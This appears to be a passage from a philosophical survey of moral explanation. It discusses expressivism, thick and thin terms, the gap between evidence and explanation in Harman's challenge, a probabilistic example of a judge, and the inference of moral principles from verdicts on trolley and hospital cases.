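Sinclair grants that moral predicates appear in good explanations. But expressivists can also account for the usefulness of these explanations, so their usefulness doesn't show that the predicates refer to moral properties.

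Sinclair gives the example of David, who uses "unjust" to express a particular kind of disapproval. David's standard is to disapprove of institutions that have a certain non-moral property, which Sinclair calls I1. When David says that injustice caused the protests in South Africa, he expresses his disapproval of the regime, and anyone who knows his standard also learns that the regime had I1. If I1 did cause the protests, he has given a good causal explanation. People also explain things this way outside ethics. A father who says that the racket next door woke the baby is expressing annoyance, but he is also right that the loud music woke her. We don't need to believe in a further property of being a racket to accept his explanation.

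The same account covers multiple realizability. David's standard may be disjunctive, so that he disapproves of anything with I1, I2 or I3. If any of these would have led to protests, we can learn this from "injustice caused the protests" but not from an explanation that mentions only I1. In the terms of program explanation, Sinclair says the uncontroversial evidence shows only that moral predicates can program for an effect, not that moral properties can.

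One drawback of this account, which Sinclair acknowledges, is that someone who doesn't know David's standard won't know which property he has picked out, and so can't assess his explanation. If a landowner and a peasant both say that injustice caused an uprising, the landowner may mean the seizure of estates and the peasant may mean the rents. If so, on Sinclair's account they have offered different causal explanations in the same words. This seems to describe correctly how such people argue, although they probably also think they disagree about what injustice is.

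His account also raises doubt about whether the moral word is indispensable. A listener who knows David's standard could replace "unjust" with "had I1, I2 or I3" and lose only the disapproval. The disapproval may be important to what David wanted to say, but it didn't help cause the protests. An expressivist who accepts this can agree with Leiter that the moral word adds nothing to the causal explanation, which doesn't help the realist.

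A realist might reply that we should take explanatory words at face value unless we have a reason not to, so if we assume that "round" refers to a property, we should assume the same of "unjust". Sinclair answers that we have a serious alternative account of "unjust", namely expressivism, but none of "round". He suggests that realists look instead for people who give moral explanations without having the relevant attitudes. A bored official who cares nothing about justice might report that an unjust tax caused a riot, and it is hard to see what attitude he is expressing. An expressivist could say that by "unjust" he means only what other people call unjust. This is plausible if he is repeating the rioters' complaint, but less so if he has compared the tax with others and concluded for himself that it is unjust.

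Sinclair's objection applies to the positive argument for realism but not to Sturgeon's defence against Harman. In that defence, Sturgeon may assume that "depraved" refers to depravity, but he can't assume this when trying to persuade an expressivist that depravity is a real property.

### Thick and thin terms

Most of the persuasive examples of moral explanation use words like "rude", "cowardly", "honest" and "oppressive". Philosophers call these thick terms, because they seem to both describe and evaluate a thing. "Good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" are thin terms, which evaluate a thing but barely describe it. Harman's challenge was about the wrongness of burning a cat. Even if rudeness and cowardice explain a great deal, we still have to ask whether this gives us any reason to believe in wrongness.

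Cline (2015), in *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin*, argues that it does not. He relies on Pekka Väyrynen's view that thick terms are not evaluative in meaning. On this view, people who use the word "lewd" usually disapprove of lewdness and know that their listeners do too, so calling a show lewd conveys disapproval without stating it. Cline compares this with one opponent of genetically modified food telling another that Jim feeds it to his children every day. The speaker is obviously criticising Jim, even though "genetically modified" doesn't mean anything bad.

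Väyrynen's evidence comes from how people use these words. Suppose two people who both disapprove of lewdness are discussing a Madonna concert, and one says it is lewd. If the other answers "No, it isn't", she is denying that the show is sexually explicit enough to count as lewd, not that lewd shows are bad. Someone who has no objection to lewdness can also say, without contradicting himself, "Whether or not the show is lewd, it isn't bad in any way because of that." If badness were part of the meaning of "lewd", this should sound confused.

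"Lewd" is a convenient example for Väyrynen, since many people today see nothing wrong with sexual display. It is harder to imagine someone sincerely saying "Whether or not it was cruel, it wasn't bad in any way because of that." Perhaps this is only because almost everyone objects to cruelty, but the difference leaves room for the view that only some thick terms are evaluative in meaning. Väyrynen's view is controversial. Cline openly assumes it and Roberts openly assumes the opposite, so her argument about Donald supports an evaluative property only if she is right about the word "rude".

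If Väyrynen is right, the best-known moral explanations lose much of their significance. Jim Morrison's lewd behaviour on stage in Miami in 1969 explains his arrest (assuming the accusations were true) equally well whether lewdness is bad or harmless. Likewise, "honesty engenders trust" supports the belief that honesty exists, but not the belief that it is good. A reductive naturalist can identify goodness with a set of descriptive properties that includes honesty, and so count this as a moral explanation after all, but nonreductive naturalists like Sturgeon can't do that without giving up their view.

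They could fall back on explanations in thin terms, but Cline thinks these are much worse. "Mother Teresa's goodness won her a Nobel Prize" is less informative than "Mother Teresa's selfless charity won her a Nobel Prize", since there are many ways of being good and the committee rewards only a few of them. Similarly, we can see why Midshipman Woodworth failed to rescue the Donner Party if we hear that he was cowardly and selfish, but if we hear only that he was no damned good, we can't tell whether he robbed banks or was merely rude in public.

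By Roberts's own standards, thin explanations do badly because they fail to discriminate. They might still be useful where a pattern extends to every kind of goodness. Cline considers the claim that moral goodness leads to a flourishing life, which would lose its generality if we replaced "goodness" with "honesty" or "kindness". He answers that a reductive naturalist could explain the same pattern, for example by identifying goodness with doing what one's ideally rational self would prescribe.

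Even if Väyrynen is mistaken and "rude" is evaluative in meaning, it doesn't entail "wrong". If the visiting speaker was selling a fake cure for cancer, Donald may have been both rude and right to interrupt. Somebody could therefore believe in rudeness because of what it explains and still doubt that any act is wrong. To support belief in wrongness in the same way, a realist needs something that wrongness explains better than properties such as cruelty and dishonesty do. The onlooker's reaction to the burning cat is not a promising example, because "wrong" also applies to forging a tax return, which would hardly have made her cry out.

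## The difference between explaining a fact and being inferable from it

Suppose that wrongness explains nothing, and that when an onlooker sees children burning a cat, the children's cruelty and her own upbringing explain everything she thinks. She may still have evidence that the children did wrong, because in ordinary life a fact is often evidence for something that doesn't explain it.

### Explanation, inference and evidence

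When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a flagpole casts a shadow as long as the pole is tall. Someone who knows that the pole is 20 metres tall can infer the length of the shadow, and someone who measures the shadow can infer the height of the pole. The pole's height and the sun's position explain the shadow's length, but the shadow doesn't explain the pole's height, which is 20 metres because somebody built it that way.

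Examples like this caused trouble for Hempel and Oppenheim's account of explanation, on which we explain something by deducing it from laws and particular facts. We can validly deduce the pole's height from its shadow using a law about light, but the deduction doesn't explain the height. The account treated all subjects alike. As Nickel describes it, explaining why an action is right requires a valid argument, just as explaining an event does.

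A falling barometer is good evidence that a storm is coming, because a drop in air pressure explains both. The falling barometer doesn't cause the storm, which is still hours away and so can't explain the reading either. So one fact can be evidence for another even though neither explains the other.

In a third kind of case, the evidence helps to explain what it is evidence for. Someone who sees a pot of water on a lit stove can know that the water will boil. The boiling doesn't explain her belief, because it hasn't happened yet. Schechter uses this example against the principle that we can know a truth independent of us only if it helps to explain how we came to believe it. Since we know that the water will boil, the principle is false. With that principle, a critic could have argued quickly from Harman's claim about the cat to the conclusion that moral truths either depend on us or are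 unknown.

Being evidence for a claim also differs from being enough to infer it. A wet pavement is evidence of rain because it makes rain more probable, but if street cleaners come by most mornings, nobody should infer rain from the wet pavement alone. Conversely, the truths of arithmetic follow from any statement about the pavement, although the pavement is no evidence for them.

Harman had discussed such cases himself. In *Thought* (1973), he proposed that we infer a statement of the form "Y because X", from which we can deduce either X or Y. Suppose a doctor says that you will get measles. Doctors have generally been right about this, and the best explanation is that they can normally tell from the symptoms. We then infer that this ability will also explain the doctor's being right about you. Competing hypotheses, such as that she misread the symptoms or that you faked them, would explain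 her being wrong. From the explanation we infer, we can deduce that you will get measles, even though your future measles explain nothing that anyone has observed so far.

In another example, Omar falls down drunk in the street and dies there of a heart attack unrelated to his drinking. An hour later a madman cuts off his head. A passer-by who sees the headless body knows that Omar is dead. But the beheading didn't kill him, and his death didn't cause the beheading, since the madman would have done the same to a man who was merely drunk. According to Harman, the passer-by relies on the generalisation that people without heads are normally dead. Explanation plays a part in this inference, but the fact she infers doesn't have to explain what she saw.

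### Evidence of wrongdoing

The fact that the children burned the cat for fun is strong evidence that they did wrong. If anything, the burning explains the wrongness rather than the other way around, because what the children did, and why they did it, makes their act wrong. The case is therefore more like the water on the stove than the proton in the cloud chamber, although the stove causes the boiling, while the burning doesn't cause the wrongness.

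We can infer from a lit stove that the water on it will boil, even though the boiling doesn't explain why the stove is lit. Similarly, the fact that wrongness doesn't explain the burning is not by itself a reason to doubt that the burning was wrong. A critic needs to find some other difference between the two cases, and the obvious place to look is how we know that heat goes with boiling and that cruelty goes with wrongness.

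### Thomson and the no-explanation argument

Judith Jarvis Thomson took up Harman's challenge in *Moral Relativism and Moral Objectivity*, a book that the two of them published together in 1996. MIT OpenCourseWare sets out the sceptical argument she discusses, under the name "no-explanation argument", roughly as follows:

1. Moral claims never explain the truth of factual claims.
2. A factual claim is evidence for a moral claim only if the moral claim explains it.
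3. Inference from factual evidence is the only way to find out that a moral claim is true.
4. So nobody can ever find out that a moral claim is true.

In the example used for premise 1, Alice keeps her word when this is hard to do. Charles comes to believe that she is good and rings some bells in her honour. Her goodness could hardly make the bells ring directly, but perhaps it explains Charles's belief, which in turn explains the ringing. The familiar objection is that Alice's keeping her word was enough to impress him. According to Cline, Thomson says the same about rudeness.

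The objection isn't conclusive. The MIT slides describe a pigeon that pecks at a crimson dot. The dot pecked at was crimson, and that was enough to make the pigeon peck, but it would be odd to conclude that its being red was irrelevant. Charles might likewise have noticed only that Alice did something nice and not what it was. But a realist doesn't have to win this argument, because premise 2 is false as it stands. If Smith stays out in the sun all day, that is evidence that he will be sunburnt tomorrow, but tomorrow's sunburn doesn't explain why he stayed out. Tilley (2020), in *Moral Explanations of Moral Beliefs*, counts Thomson among the philosophers who hold that moral facts are sometimes knowable even if they explain no natural facts.

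The sunburn example is a weaker objection to Harman's argument than to premise 2. Premise 2 is about individual facts, whereas Harman's premise in *Ethics and observation* requires only that hypotheses of a given sort *sometimes* explain what we observe. Hypotheses about sunburn easily meet this condition, since yesterday's sunburn explains why Smith winces when he puts on his shirt. Schechter's refined version also allows us to believe that this particular pot will boil. The sunburn case is not parallel to the moral one, because the sceptic holds that no moral fact has ever explained anything.

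To refute Harman's version, a realist needs a property that we have good evidence for but that never explains any observation. There are many such properties, such as Ben Nevis's being more than twice as tall as the Eiffel Tower. Surveyors' measurements leave no doubt about this, but it has probably never explained anything that anyone observed. Harman could treat this example as he treats the average American citizen. The two heights do explain things, and we can say exactly how the comparison depends on them. A reductive naturalist can hope to say something similar about wrongness, but a nonreductive naturalist or a robust realist can't.

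Elizabeth Tropman attacks the demand for explanation differently. She argues that it makes no sense to ask whether the justice of Alice's action explains Charles's belief that it was just unless we already find his belief credible, and whether moral beliefs are credible is the point at issue. Tilley replies that the sceptic wants an explanation of the existence of Charles's belief, not of its content. A belief's existence can need explaining even if the belief has no credibility of its own. If a drunk stranger insists that there is a fire in the cellar, we may have no reason to trust his word, but if the best explanation of his conviction is that he saw flames, we should call the fire brigade. So the demand is intelligible, and a realist has to answer it.

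### Testing moral claims without moral explanations

McGrath (2021), in *Moral Confirmation vs. Moral Explanation*, uses the difference between evidence and explanation to divide Harman's challenge into two parts. Harman claims that we can't test moral principles as we test scientific ones. McGrath argues that this claim relies on the view that confirmation is the converse of explanation, so that evidence confirms only what explains it. If we reject that view, we can agree with naturalists such as Sturgeon that moral principles are open to empirical testing, even if we are realists who think that moral facts are necessary, cause nothing, and are knowable a priori.

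Phillips (2020), in a review of McGrath's 2019 book *Moral Knowledge*, describes how an observation might count against a moral claim. Suppose you believe that a certain kind of behaviour is seriously wrong, and that a particular person is morally upright and wouldn't regularly do anything seriously wrong. Then you discover that she regularly behaves in this way. For example, you might think it seriously wrong to lie to dying patients about their prospects, and then learn that a nurse you greatly admire often does it. You could decide that you had misjudged her, but depending on the details, it may be more reasonable to become less confident that such lies are seriously wrong.

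McGrath calls this direct confirmation, or in this case disconfirmation. On her definition, confirmation is indirect when the evidence supports a moral claim by supporting a non-moral claim that would make it true. For example, a laboratory's finding that a factory's waste is poisoning a river indirectly supports the claim that dumping the waste there is wrong. Phillips finds the argument persuasive but thinks the label "direct" could mislead, because the nurse's conduct bears on the moral claim only if we assume she is upright.

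Scientists also need auxiliary assumptions to test a hypothesis, such as that the thermometer works, but the assumption about the nurse is itself a moral one. Someone who doubted that anyone is morally upright, or that anything is wrong, would learn from her conduct only that she lies to patients. McGrath's argument therefore succeeds against the claim that experience can't bear on moral beliefs at all. It doesn't show how a person with no moral beliefs could acquire some through observation, but nobody claims to have shown this.

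McGrath still thinks moral explanations differ from certain non-moral ones in an important metaphysical way. One candidate for the difference is that protons produce trails, whereas wrongness produces nothing that an onlooker sees. Phillips draws a similar lesson from T. M. Scanlon, who distinguishes pure normative claims, which neither make nor presuppose claims about natural facts, from mixed ones, which do. "Causing pain for fun is wrong" is plausibly pure, and "These children acted wrongly" is mixed. The truth of the mixed claim depends on what the children did, but the truth of the pure claim doesn't vary with any natural fact. Phillips suggests that morality may be independent of empirical facts in the way mathematics is. This independence would concern what moral truths depend on, and would leave open whether empirical facts can be evidence for them.

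Separating these issues seems sensible. Railton (1998), in *Moral explanation and moral objectivity*, a response to Harman and Thomson's book, had already denied that disputes about moral explanation concern a single issue. But a critic can fully accept McGrath's distinction and still ask how strong the evidence for a moral claim can be if the moral facts have no influence on that evidence.

### A judge who responds only to a natural feature

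The evidence can be very strong, as a constructed example shows. Suppose that half of all acts are wrong. A natural feature N, such as causing pain, is present in 90 per cent of wrong acts and in 10 per cent of the others. A judge condemns 95 per cent of acts with N and 5 per cent of acts without it, and does so whether or not they are wrong. If she considers 2,000 acts in these proportions, the results are as follows:

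| | With N | Without N | Condemned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 wrong acts | 900 | 100 | 855 + 5 = 860 |
| 1,000 other acts | 100 | 900 | 95 + 45 = 140 |

The judge condemns 1,000 acts, and 860 of them are wrong. So if we know only that she condemned an act, the probability that it was wrong rises from 0.50 to 0.86. In symbols, with W for the act's being wrong and C for her condemning it:

P(W | C) = P(C | W) × P(W) / P(C) = 0.86 × 0.50 / 0.50 = 0.86

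But once N is fixed, wrongness has no influence on her verdicts. She condemns 95 per cent of acts with N, whether or not they are wrong. If we already know that an act has N, the probability that it is wrong is 0.90, and learning that she condemned it doesn't change that. Similarly, we learn nothing more about the storm from the barometer if we have already measured the air pressure.

Some philosophers would take this example to illustrate a general truth about evidence. William Roche and Elliott Sober hold that in confirmation "there is nothing special about explanatoriness". On their view, a hypothesis gets no extra support from explaining the evidence, and only how strongly the two are correlated matters. In *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation*, Lange (2023) argues that they fail to establish this and that explanation does have a special role. In *Putting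 explanation back into "inference to the best explanation"*, Lange also criticises a common attempt to secure that role by fitting inference to the best explanation into a Bayesian framework, in which evidence raises and lowers probabilities as the judge's verdict does in this example.

The realist doesn't need Roche and Sober to be right. Even if a hypothesis gains extra support by explaining the evidence, one that explains none of it might still have some support, and the judge's verdicts show how.

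### What the figures assume

A sceptic will answer that we built the result into our assumptions. Anyone who watches the judge for long enough can find out that she condemns 95 per cent of acts with N and 5 per cent of the rest. But nobody can find out by watching her or the acts that N is present in 90 per cent of wrong acts and 10 per cent of others. Those two figures assume a link between N and wrongness, and the dispute is over what entitles us to assume it.

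The sceptic can reverse the figures. Suppose N is present in 10 per cent of wrong acts and 90 per cent of others, as might be implied by a perverse moral theory on which causing pain is usually fine. The same judge now condemns 140 of the wrong acts and 860 of the others, so her condemnation lowers the probability that an act is wrong from 0.50 to 0.14. If N is equally common in both groups, her verdict leaves the probability at 0.50.

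We can't tell from her record which set of figures is correct. On both the original and the reversed figures, N is present in half of all acts, and she condemns 95 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. However many cases we collect, they will fit both sets equally well. Someone who starts out thinking the two sets equally likely will therefore learn nothing about wrongness from a condemnation, since the average of 0.86 and 0.14 is 0.50.

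We can settle the question for the barometer by recording its readings and checking whether storms follow. To check N against wrongness in this way, we would need a list of wrong acts, which we could draw up only by making moral judgments. Another judge wouldn't help, because we would need to know how closely her verdicts correlate with wrongness. The sceptic also thinks that no moral theory has the independent support that physical theory has.

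This reply is strong, but every calculation like the one above begins with probabilities that the evidence in question didn't supply. Even the belief that water will boil tomorrow as it did yesterday assumes that the future will resemble the past, which yesterday's boiling can't establish without circular reasoning. A sceptic who refuses to make any such assumption must give up the belief about water along with the moral facts. So some links must be legitimate starting points. The realist still has to argue that the link between cruelty and wrongness is one of them, and the example of the judge doesn't help with that.

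### A weaker explanatory requirement

A critic of moral facts can accept everything we ordinarily believe about pots and storms by relaxing the explanatory requirement. On the weaker version, we may hold a belief only if what we believe either helps to explain our evidence or follows from something that does. The belief that a pot will boil meets this requirement, because the theory that explains why earlier pots boiled implies that this one will too if it stays on the heat. Our belief about how the heights of Ben Nevis and the Eiffel Tower compare also meets it. The stricter principle that Pust attributes to Harman would rule out both beliefs, since neither fact helps to explain our judgments.

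*The Explanatory Argument for Nihilism* contains a similar two-part condition: a non-moral fact is evidence for a moral fact if and only if it entails the moral fact or the moral fact is part of its best explanation. This is too strict to extend beyond ethics. That the stove is lit doesn't entail that the water will boil, and the boiling doesn't explain why the stove is lit, so by this standard we would have no evidence that the water will boil. The weaker requirement avoids this problem by letting us reason from the evidence to whatever explains it, and from there to further consequences.

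It isn't obvious whether the wrongness of burning the cat passes the test. The best explanation of the onlooker's judgment includes the children's cruelty. If the act is wrong, then by supervenience any act exactly like it in every non-moral respect must also be wrong. In that sense the wrongness follows from the non-moral facts, and the handout's premise that no non-moral fact entails a moral fact is false.

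But this sense of "follows" is much too broad. Nobody has proved Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true, it couldn't have been false, so in this sense it follows from the existence of the cat. Yet the cat's existence plainly doesn't justify us in believing it. The requirement must therefore mean that the believer can recognise that one thing follows from another.

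The onlooker needs a principle such as "Pointless cruelty is wrong" to recognise that the wrongness follows from the cruelty, and her belief in that principle must also meet the requirement. The principle that water boils when heated meets it easily, because it helps explain why water boiled in many earlier pots. "Pointless cruelty is wrong" explains why burning the cat was wrong, and why tormenting a prisoner would be, but the sceptic doesn't accept these moral facts as evidence.

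A reductive naturalist who can justify identifying wrongness with a natural property may be able to meet the requirement. Other realists could say that the principle about cruelty is a conceptual truth, so anyone who denies it does not fully understand the word "wrong". But the extreme nihilist seems to understand the word and still denies that anything is wrong. These realists would then have to reject even the weaker requirement or argue that some moral claims are part of our evidence. If our evidence includes the fact that burning the cat was wrong, a principle that explains why it was wrong gains support in much the same way as a scientific law that explains its instances.

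## Inferring moral principles from verdicts on cases

Most moral philosophers take it for granted that acts like burning the cat are wrong and go on to ask why. They then treat the best answer as something they have reason to believe. They are explaining the content of a verdict, not the event of someone's judging, so the onlooker's upbringing is beside the point. LibreTexts' *Inference to the Best Moral Explanation* sets out the pattern roughly as follows:

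1. A moral verdict seems true, and we want to know what makes it true.
2. A certain principle would explain this.
3. The principle explains it better than its rivals do.
4. So the principle is probably true, and so is whatever follows from it.

The usual explanatory virtues apply, and it also counts in a principle's favour if it gives answers about new cases.

Peter Singer begins with the verdict that racism and sexism are wrong. He argues that they are wrong because they violate a principle of equal consideration of interests. Many animals have interests too, so ignoring theirs also violates the principle. Tom Regan begins with the verdict that the Tuskegee Syphilis Study was wrong. In that study, American government doctors left hundreds of black men untreated for decades to see how the disease developed. Regan argues that this was wrong because the men had rights to life, bodily integrity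 and respectful treatment, and that being the "subject of a life" is enough to give someone these rights. Many animals are subjects of a life too. Anyone who condemns the study but not similar experiments on animals must revise one of these views or find a relevant difference between the cases.

Each principle also explains the other philosopher's example. The Tuskegee doctors ignored the men's interests, and racists deny people respectful treatment. To choose between two principles that agree about clear cases, we need a case on which they disagree.

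### Three principles and two hospitals

Harman's hospital cases do this for principles about saving lives. It seems right to save five patients instead of one in the emergency room, but clearly wrong to kill the healthy man in Room 306 for his organs, even though that would also save five. The table also includes a slightly adapted case from Philippa Foot, in which a judge can stop rioters from killing five people only by having an innocent man executed.

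| Principle | Emergency room | Room 306 | The judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always save the greater number | Save the five | Kill the man | Execute him |
| Always save the greater number, except by taking organs from a healthy patient | Save the five | Leave him alone | Execute him |
| Save as many as you can without killing anyone | Save the five | Leave him alone | Refuse |

The first principle is the simplest, but it gives the wrong answer in Room 306 if our verdict there is correct. The second gives the right answer in both hospitals, but only because we added an exception to get that result, and it would still let the doctor cut up a healthy visitor. We could add another exception for visitors and a third for judges, but each would deal only with the case that prompted it. The third principle handles all these cases with a single restriction, which also explains why a man may not poison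 his rich aunt and give her money to famine relief. Because it explains more cases, the third principle is better even though it is slightly less simple.

The third principle forbids diverting the trolley from five people towards one, because whoever diverts it kills the one, yet most people think diverting it is permissible. We could weaken the restriction so that it forbids only using a person as a means of saving others. The doctor needs the man in Room 306 to save the others, whereas diverting the trolley would save the five even if the other track were empty.

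We could also give up the verdict that a bystander may divert the trolley. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who had done much to make the trolley problem famous, eventually gave it up. In 2008 she argued that a bystander who would not sacrifice himself to save the five may not sacrifice somebody else, and so must not divert the trolley.

This process aims at what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles and considered verdicts fit together. Neither has automatic priority. Giving up a verdict is easier to justify if we can say what misled us. For example, many Americans once found it obvious that marriage between black and white people was wrong. No principle they could accept in other cases explained why it would be wrong, and prejudice explained why they thought so.

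A defender of "Always save the greater number" could similarly argue that we may recoil at Room 306 because we are thinking of real hospitals, where transplants fail and patients would stay away if doctors behaved like this. But the killing still seems wrong if we stipulate that every transplant will succeed and nobody will find out. The defender would also have to give up the verdicts about the judge and the aunt, and a principle loses support with every confident verdict it requires us to reject.

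### What kind of explanation a principle gives

A principle about killing explains constitutively, not causally, why the doctor's act is wrong. Väyrynen, in *Varieties of Normative Explanation*, adds that such explanations can be correct even if no one has thought of them. This objectivity is modest, because Väyrynen allows "fact" to be read in the thin sense that expressivists accept. Expressivists can therefore infer principles from verdicts as realists do, so the method's success would not favour realism.

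Two principles can give the same verdict on every possible case and still explain those verdicts differently. Suppose that, necessarily, God commands an act if and only if it maximises happiness, and that these are exactly the right acts. Väyrynen points out that "It is right because God commands it" would still be false if the act is right because it maximises happiness. The third principle in the table has a similar rival, on which the doctor must bring about the best outcome, and every outcome in which she has killed ranks below every outcome in which she hasn't. The rival forbids exactly the same acts, but according to it, killing the man is wrong because the outcome would be worse.

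Verdicts about which acts are wrong cannot favour either of these explanations over the other, so we have to compare them in other ways, such as by asking which gives the more plausible reason for sparing the man. Väyrynen argues that a claim about why an act is wrong is a moral claim, since people with rival moral outlooks dispute it. If so, the method has to start from moral verdicts about both which acts are wrong and why.

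Selim Berker doubts that principles explain particular moral facts. On the view he criticises, a principle is a universal generalisation, and a generalisation is true because its instances are. The doctor's act would then be wrong because it kills the man, and adding that all such killings are wrong would explain nothing further. Väyrynen describes two replies. Derek Baker holds that principles explain by unifying, as when they show that a lie and a theft are wrong for the same reason. Others compare principles to laws: driving through a school zone at 50 miles per hour is illegal partly because a law prohibits exceeding 20.

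Baker's reply is enough to save the inference, because we preferred the third principle for unifying the cases of Room 306, the judge and the aunt. But if principles only unify cases, inferring one is more like generalising from a sample than like inferring a proton from its trail. *Inference to the Best Explanation and Justification in Ethics* (1997) accordingly calls the method "ethical abduction", presents it as an analogue of scientific explanation rather than an instance of it, and defends it as valid but limited.

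### Principles with exceptions

Room 306 refutes "Always save the greater number" because one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all cases. Leibowitz (2011), in *Scientific Explanation and Moral Explanation*, denies that moral explanations need exceptionless principles. They would need such principles if Hempel and Oppenheim were right that explaining something means deducing it from a law. But philosophers have searched for exceptionless moral principles for centuries without success, and explanations in other subjects work without exceptionless laws. A historian can explain why Germany declared war on Russia in 1914 by citing the assassination at Sarajevo and the alliances of the time, although there is no known law that such events always lead to war.

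Some explanations rely on generalisations that hold only when other things are equal. Peter Lipton takes these to describe dispositions. A match is disposed to light when struck, and it keeps this disposition in a jar without oxygen, where it won't light. Similarly, saving more lives might tend to make an act right, even though the killing overrides that tendency in Room 306. On this reading, the case doesn't refute "Save the greater number", but the doctor can no longer rely on the principle to decide what to do.

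The danger, as with "Honesty engenders trust", is that nothing could then count against the principle. Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey suggest that a hedged law avoids this if each exception has an interfering factor that explains both the exception and something else. The fact that the doctor would be killing someone meets this condition, since it also explains why the judge must refuse. Leibowitz reports that some philosophers find the condition too permissive, but it explains what was wrong with the special exception for hospital patients.

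According to a review of Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge's *Principled Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, generalists support moral principles, while particularists reject them but are still realists about what moral judgments concern in a particular context. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, thinks a feature that counts in favour of one act may be irrelevant to another, or even count against it. For example, the pleasure an act gives usually counts in its favour, but a torturer's pleasure seems to make the torture worse.

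McKeever and Ridge reply with an inference to the best explanation that starts from a different fact, namely that some people can tell what is right in a wide range of situations. According to Leibowitz's *Explaining Moral Knowledge* (2014), they think the best explanation is that such a person has absorbed a manageable set of exceptionless principles. On their account, she has a kind of mental checklist of everything that could be a reason and everything that could cancel, strengthen or weaken one. She checks which items are present and deduces a verdict from the principle that covers them.

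They claim two advantages for this account. It explains how a wise person, whom they call Wanda, could judge correctly in an entirely alien culture once she knew the non-moral facts, because her checklist would already cover them. It also explains why moral knowledge doesn't seem to come wholly from experience. Wanda knows the principles a priori and learns from experience only which of them apply. Dancy has to say that she knows a priori that a particular act is right, and it is hard to understand how she could, since the act could easily have been different and wrong.

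Leibowitz answers that practical wisdom may be a skill. An experienced off-road motorcyclist can handle unfamiliar ground without a list of every possible surface. She might need practice in a radically different landscape, but we would not conclude that she had never been skilled. Likewise, someone who judges as well as Wanda in familiar and fairly similar societies, but can form no judgment in a radically alien one, still seems wise. The checklist account also makes moral knowledge all or nothing, since people without the full list could not use it to reach verdicts. Yet most of us can know that an act is dangerous without knowing everything that could make an act dangerous. Leibowitz also suggests that we may know a priori that keeping a promise normally counts in an act's favour, which allows for exceptions.

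Leibowitz's argument is stronger. If the checklist is supposed to describe how wise people think, it needs psychological evidence, and McKeever and Ridge offer none. It also fits poorly with reflective equilibrium, since someone who could reach verdicts only by applying principles would have no independent verdicts to use in correcting those principles. But Leibowitz's reply doesn't show that no exceptionless principles exist. Both sides also assume that some people have moral knowledge, which a sceptic about moral facts denies.

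### Whether verdicts are evidence

In *Ethical Evidence, Ethical Experience, and Shamelessness*, Chappell doubts that it makes sense to say a theory should fit a pattern to moral data. Even in science, she says, explanations need not be general. An explanation of the Wall Street Crash, for example, is not general in the way Newton's laws are. She would count as ethical evidence any evidence of harm and benefit, moments of being struck by a value, and first-person stories, especially those of people who have suffered oppression. What former slaves said about slavery should normally override what their owners said.

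This is a good reason not to rely only on brief verdicts about imaginary doctors. But we can use a former slave's testimony when we infer a principle, because we can learn from it what slavery did to people and may correct our verdicts about slavery as a result. Tom Hurka, commenting on Chappell's essay, asks how being struck by a value differs from having an intuition. He thinks her language is, if anything, less cautious, because most philosophers who appeal to intuitions admit that these can be mistaken.

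The sceptic's objection is more fundamental. We dismissed the old verdict against interracial marriage partly because prejudice explained why people accepted it. The sceptic treats all our moral verdicts this way and concludes that our only evidence is that we judge as we do, which supports conclusions about us but not about right and wrong. This looks especially plausible for Room 306, since the case is imagined. Pust points out that Sturgeon's counterfactual test doesn't help with such cases. The description fixes the non-moral facts, and if we change them until killing the man is permissible, we are judging a different act.

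Pust nevertheless thinks that the sceptic's demand undermines itself. According to the strong principle he attributes to Harman, people are justified in believing only reports of their own judgments and whatever helps to explain those judgments. The principle is not such a report, and its truth doesn't seem to explain why anyone judges anything, since it is a claim about what people are entitled to believe. So if the principle is true, nobody can justifiably believe it, and a sceptic can't use it to justify a conclusion about morality.

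It is also hard to see how anyone could argue for the principle. A sceptic might say it is obvious or generalise from examples, such as the physicist who is entitled to believe in the proton and the one who isn't because he is too eager for a result. Either way, the sceptic treats the content of an intuition as evidence. Generalising from examples is also the method that took us from the hospital cases to a principle about killing, except that the verdicts here are about justified belief rather than right and wrong. Pust adds that the sample is biased, because the examples that favour the principle all concern empirical beliefs.

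A sceptic could reply that she assumes intuitions justify beliefs only to show that they don't. If intuitions justify beliefs and the explanatory principle is intuitive, then we are justified in believing the principle, which implies that intuitions don't justify beliefs. Pust answers that the principle isn't intuitive, at least once we see how much it rules out. Even if it had some appeal, the many intuitions against it would outweigh that appeal.

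Pust's argument is convincing against the strong principle, but Schechter's version is less vulnerable to it. His version requires us to stop believing in properties that turn out to explain nothing, unless our evidence includes them. But justification is also a property, and if it explains nothing, this version seems to require us to stop believing that any belief is justified. A defender could answer that justification is a natural property, such as being the product of a reliable method, and that it does explain things. She would then have to explain why a naturalist can't say the same about wrongness.

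Pust accepts that a more selective scepticism might succeed, provided it relied on a fault in moral intuitions that intuitions about justification don't share. Disagreement is one candidate, though philosophers also disagree a good deal about justification. Even if every sceptical argument of this kind failed, that would not show that moral verdicts are good evidence.

A realist can go further and count some moral truths as part of our evidence, as Schechter suggests. Those truths then don't have to explain anything. "Burning a cat for fun is wrong" is a much better candidate than any verdict about the trolley, since hardly anyone doubts it and it doesn't depend on a delicate theory. Timothy Williamson holds that our evidence is whatever we know, so this claim is part of our evidence if we know it. The sceptic will deny that we know it, and Williamson's view can't settle whether we do.

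The realist can also point out that scientists don't normally limit their evidence to facts about their own minds. The physicist writes in his notebook that there was a trail, not that he thought he saw one. But a colleague who doubts him can check a photograph of the chamber, while someone who doubts our verdict on Room 306 can only compare it with other verdicts.

Comparing verdicts can expose the ones that don't fit the rest, but it can't show whether enough of them were true to begin with, which is what a sceptic would ask Sturgeon. Someone who started out thinking cruelty admirable could make his principles and verdicts fully consistent and still end up defending cruelty.

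The same method would have worked just as well for people who believed in witches. Suppose some villagers agreed that a curse had killed one farmer's cow and that another curse had lamed his neighbour's horse. If they noticed that both men had recently turned away a beggar, they might have inferred that witches curse people who refuse them charity. This principle is simple, covers both cases, and has no ad hoc exceptions. Further cases of the same kind would have made it look even better, without making it any more likely that there were witches.

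## Reasons to believe in moral facts that explain nothing

Many robust realists accept that the wrongness of burning a cat explains neither the onlooker's judgment nor anything else in the natural world. They still believe in wrongness, because they think we can have good reason to believe in a fact that explains nothing. Some try to say what this reason is, while others think it was a mistake to require moral facts to explain anything.

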